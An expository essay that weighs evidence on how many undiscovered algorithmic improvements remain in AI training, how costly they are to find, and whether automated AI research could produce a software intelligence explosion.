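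Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could work for training tricks. If two companies each find 20 improvements independently and ten are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10, or 40. If only two are the same, it is 200. Both companies will tend to find the easiest ideas, so the true total is probably larger than the estimate. Outsiders can't do this calculation because the companies keep most of their findings secret.

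Some improvements have a known limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Learning algorithms have no obvious limit of this kind. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that they have a lot of room to improve, because the first AI systems able to automate AI research will probably need orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up. If that comparison is right, large improvements are possible whatever the retests show, but it doesn't show whether small changes to a transformer could achieve them.

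### Good ideas that fail small tests

The measured hit rate could also be too low, because almost all tests use small models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms might make small models worse and large ones better, so researchers without enough compute could neither discover nor use them.

Imagine a trick whose multiplier grows with compute *C* according to

multiplier = 0.7 × (*C*/*C*₀)^0.1

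where *C*₀ is the compute used in a small test. At that size the multiplier is 0.7, so the trick wastes compute and most researchers would drop it. With 100,000 times as much compute, it would be worth 2.2×. A second test with ten times the compute of the first would give 0.88, and a third with 100 times would give 1.11. Somebody who ran all three could see the trend and predict the gain without a full-scale run, provided that the noise was small enough.

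The success rate of such predictions is central to Josephson's view. He estimates that compute-dependent advances, which help mainly at large scale, account for perhaps 99 percent of past efficiency gains. He concludes that the speed of any takeoff depends on how easily AI systems can find more of these advances.

The 99 percent seems too high. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates that Josephson's team took from published papers put the share from compute-dependent advances at about 85 percent. That is still a large majority, but Josephson adds that nearly all the examples his team could find were the Transformer and its derivatives. One invention is a small sample to generalize from. It is also a poor example of a gain that small tests miss. The Transformer's benefit grew with scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found a large advantage over the LSTM even in models with only a few million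 parameters.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This shows that one recipe's results can be predictable across scales, but choosing between many recipes is harder because a small error in each prediction can change their ranking. Josephson accepts that extrapolation helps, but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 chips, which most other researchers can't afford.

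A company could settle much of this by testing a batch of new ideas in small models, writing down the gain it expects from each at full scale, and then testing them all in large models, including those that appeared to fail. If the small tests ranked the ideas well, Josephson's bottleneck would matter less. If several of the best large-scale results came from ideas that had failed the small tests, he would be right, and the low hit rates in published retests would mean little for companies with large budgets.

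### The price of a success

Cheap automated trials could make a low hit rate tolerable. At the 3 percent that Karpathy's agent achieved, a success takes about 33 trials on average, so it costs about $330 if each trial costs $10. Few researchers would enjoy running experiments that fail 97 percent of the time, but a program can run them overnight.

Finding a good idea costs far more if every candidate needs a large test. Suppose 1,000 candidates include 30 good ones, and a convincing test costs $100,000. Testing them all would cost $100 million, or $3.3 million per success. A $10 test that passes 80 percent of the good ideas and 5 percent of the useless ones would leave 24 good ideas and about 49 useless ones. Testing only these at full scale would cost about $7.3 million, or roughly $300,000 per success. This saving would disappear if the small test passed good and useless ideas at the same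 rate.

Better judgment about which ideas to try would also make wins easier to find, but only if past results help predict what will work. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) compares possible innovations to a landscape whose heights nobody can see. AI could help a great deal with the choice if the landscape has a hidden structure, but if every height is an independent random draw, AI can't help and progress depends on how many ideas people can test. The tricks that survived retesting suggest at least some structure. Gates, for example, have helped in feed-forward layers, in attention and in Qwen's residual connections, so a success in one part of the network was a useful hint about where to look next.

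So far, agents seem to run out of good ideas quickly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps harvest apples but picks only the low-hanging fruit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a METR experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun that is consistent with this. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent of speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

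The agents' curve came from a single run, and it shows only how many improvements those agents could find, not how many remained. A stronger model might find more. METR published the result in July 2026, and three months later Brunborg's n-gram hints made runs in the same contest six times as fast.

We don't yet know whether more automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In their main model, the two were strong substitutes. In an alternative model, in which experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the elasticity was close to zero, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra compute. The data on wages and research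 compute were too limited to show which model is right.

### Byrnes and Amodei on progress since the Transformer

Byrnes believes better learning algorithms have contributed much less than most people assume. He estimates that changes to architectures, optimizers and similar parts, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He allows 2× to 3× for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes together, and another 2× for everything that Gundlach and colleagues left out, which multiply to at most 9×.

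The last factor is a guess, and Byrnes says he is far from an expert. He first put the total at 3× to 5×, then raised it after readers objected. One reader listed 15 techniques from DeepSeek and Moonshot models that the study by Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A coauthor replied that the study covered only the years up to mid-2023. Failed retests are a good reason not to credit each of the 15 with its published multiplier, but they don't show that 2× is the right allowance for all of them together.

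Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was cutting the compute needed for a given result by about 4× a year. A 2020 paper from his team had put the rate at 1.68×, and he thought it had probably sped up since. Byrnes takes this to imply a total of at least 3,000× over seven years, which he finds impossible to believe, and he suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60 to 40 percent until its engineers restore it to 60. If the company counts the repair as a 1.5× algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips at full value, it has counted the same improvement twice.

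But Amodei gave 4× as a current rate, not as an average over seven years. If the rate had risen by a constant percentage each year, from 1.68× in 2020 to 4× in 2025, the total for those five years would be about 120×. That is still far more than Byrnes's estimate, but Amodei's multipliers include ways to run a model more efficiently on its hardware, which Byrnes counts separately, and they may include better data. Amodei also knows about unpublished work at Anthropic that outsiders can't check.

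Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019, a saving of roughly 600×. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for 6× of this, better learning algorithms for 5×, hardware-specific optimizations for 2.5× and better data for 8×. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they aren't independent evidence, but they do show that a very large saving is compatible with modest progress in the algorithms themselves.

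An AI company could test both estimates by training models of several sizes with its 2020 recipe and its current one, on the same text and chips. A gap of 100× at the largest size would show that Byrnes's figure is much too low. With a gap below 10×, a rate of 4× a year could be right only if most of it came from data, hardware-specific work or very recent discoveries.

Byrnes uses his low estimate to argue that takeoff would be sudden. He contrasts two views of machine-learning research. In the first, which he associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, people who start on a problem soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. In the second, every approach can be improved by orders of magnitude, but finding the improvements takes thousands of person-years. Byrnes thinks the small gains since the Transformer support the first view. If so, the developers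 of a new paradigm that replaced language models could get close to its full power quickly, without years of gradual improvement to warn everyone else. He expects the new paradigm to need little compute and no large collection of training data, which would make experiments even faster.

The evidence for this is weak, as Byrnes partly concedes. A small total after years of work could mean that few improvements exist, or that many exist but are hard to find, and the second school predicts that difficulty. Image recognition also provides evidence against the claim. OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, so the first successful version still left much room for improvement. The retests also concern changes within a paradigm, so they can't show how likely a new one is. If researchers found another 100×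 improvement in transformers with scale and data held fixed, Byrnes should become less confident of a sudden takeoff, because early versions of a new paradigm might then take years to improve too.

### Whether AI research could speed itself up

The remaining supply matters most for the loop in which AI systems improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought describes the supply with a number *r*, which is how many times software doubles in capability or efficiency when the cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Each doubling then takes

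2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last and progress fizzles out. If *r* is 3, each takes only 0.63 times as long and progress explodes. The dividing line is at 1.

A low hit rate doesn't lower *r*, because research effort already includes work on failed ideas. *r* falls if successes become rarer as research continues. Estimates of *r* can be too high if they rely on inflated figures for past progress.

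Forethought's best guess for *r* was between 1 and 4. It cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for research on fixed hardware, partly because researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale of compute, which they couldn't do if the scale stopped growing. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But they say the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and they find the evidence mixed on whether experiments do have to grow that way.

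*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how close AI companies are to this kind of acceleration. By its calculation, progress would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capability made research at least 15 percent more productive. The recent figure is about 9 percent, and even that relies on Anthropic staff's own estimate that AI had made them four times as productive, which is probably too high.

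The threshold, and therefore whether the companies have passed it, depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, which is disputed. The 15 percent figure is based on a rate of 3× a year. With the paper's other inputs unchanged, the threshold would be about 42 percent at 1.5× a year, the paper's rate for small-scale training. At 10× a year, Ho's guess for all of AI software, it would be about 7 percent, and the companies would already have passed it.

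Past gains are an even less certain guide if they depended on growing compute. Forethought calculates from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results that efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the growing budgets of the largest developers, but only about every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 FLOPs. This is a reason to expect slower progress on a fixed stock of chips. For example, replacing the faster trend with the slower one would lower an estimate of *r* from 1.4 to about 0.75, which would change the predicted outcome from an explosion to a fizzle.

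Forethought also gives an argument for raising the estimate. Each increase in compute may unlock a new pool of improvements that were useless or invisible before. If automated research began when training runs used 10^32 FLOPs, it might find many algorithms that nobody could have discovered at 10^27, and we could infer little about the size of the new pool from the old ones. But this mainly makes the forecast less certain, because a new pool could just as well be smaller than the old ones.

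Scale dependence also matters for regulation. Some proposals would cap the size of training runs and ban research on better algorithms, because such research could let people build dangerous systems below the cap. If most improvements need large runs, the cap would work for longer than past trends suggest and the ban would be less necessary. Forethought is more doubtful about plans that let compute grow while holding back algorithmic progress, because more compute makes the best algorithms easier to notice.

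A developer could estimate *r* more directly by keeping a research group's compute fixed for a year or two while adding people or AI agents. If each doubling of efficiency took more than twice as much work as the one before, *r* would be below 1 and the explosion Forethought describes would be unlikely on those chips. If each doubling took less than twice as much work, the loop could accelerate even though most of the ideas failed.
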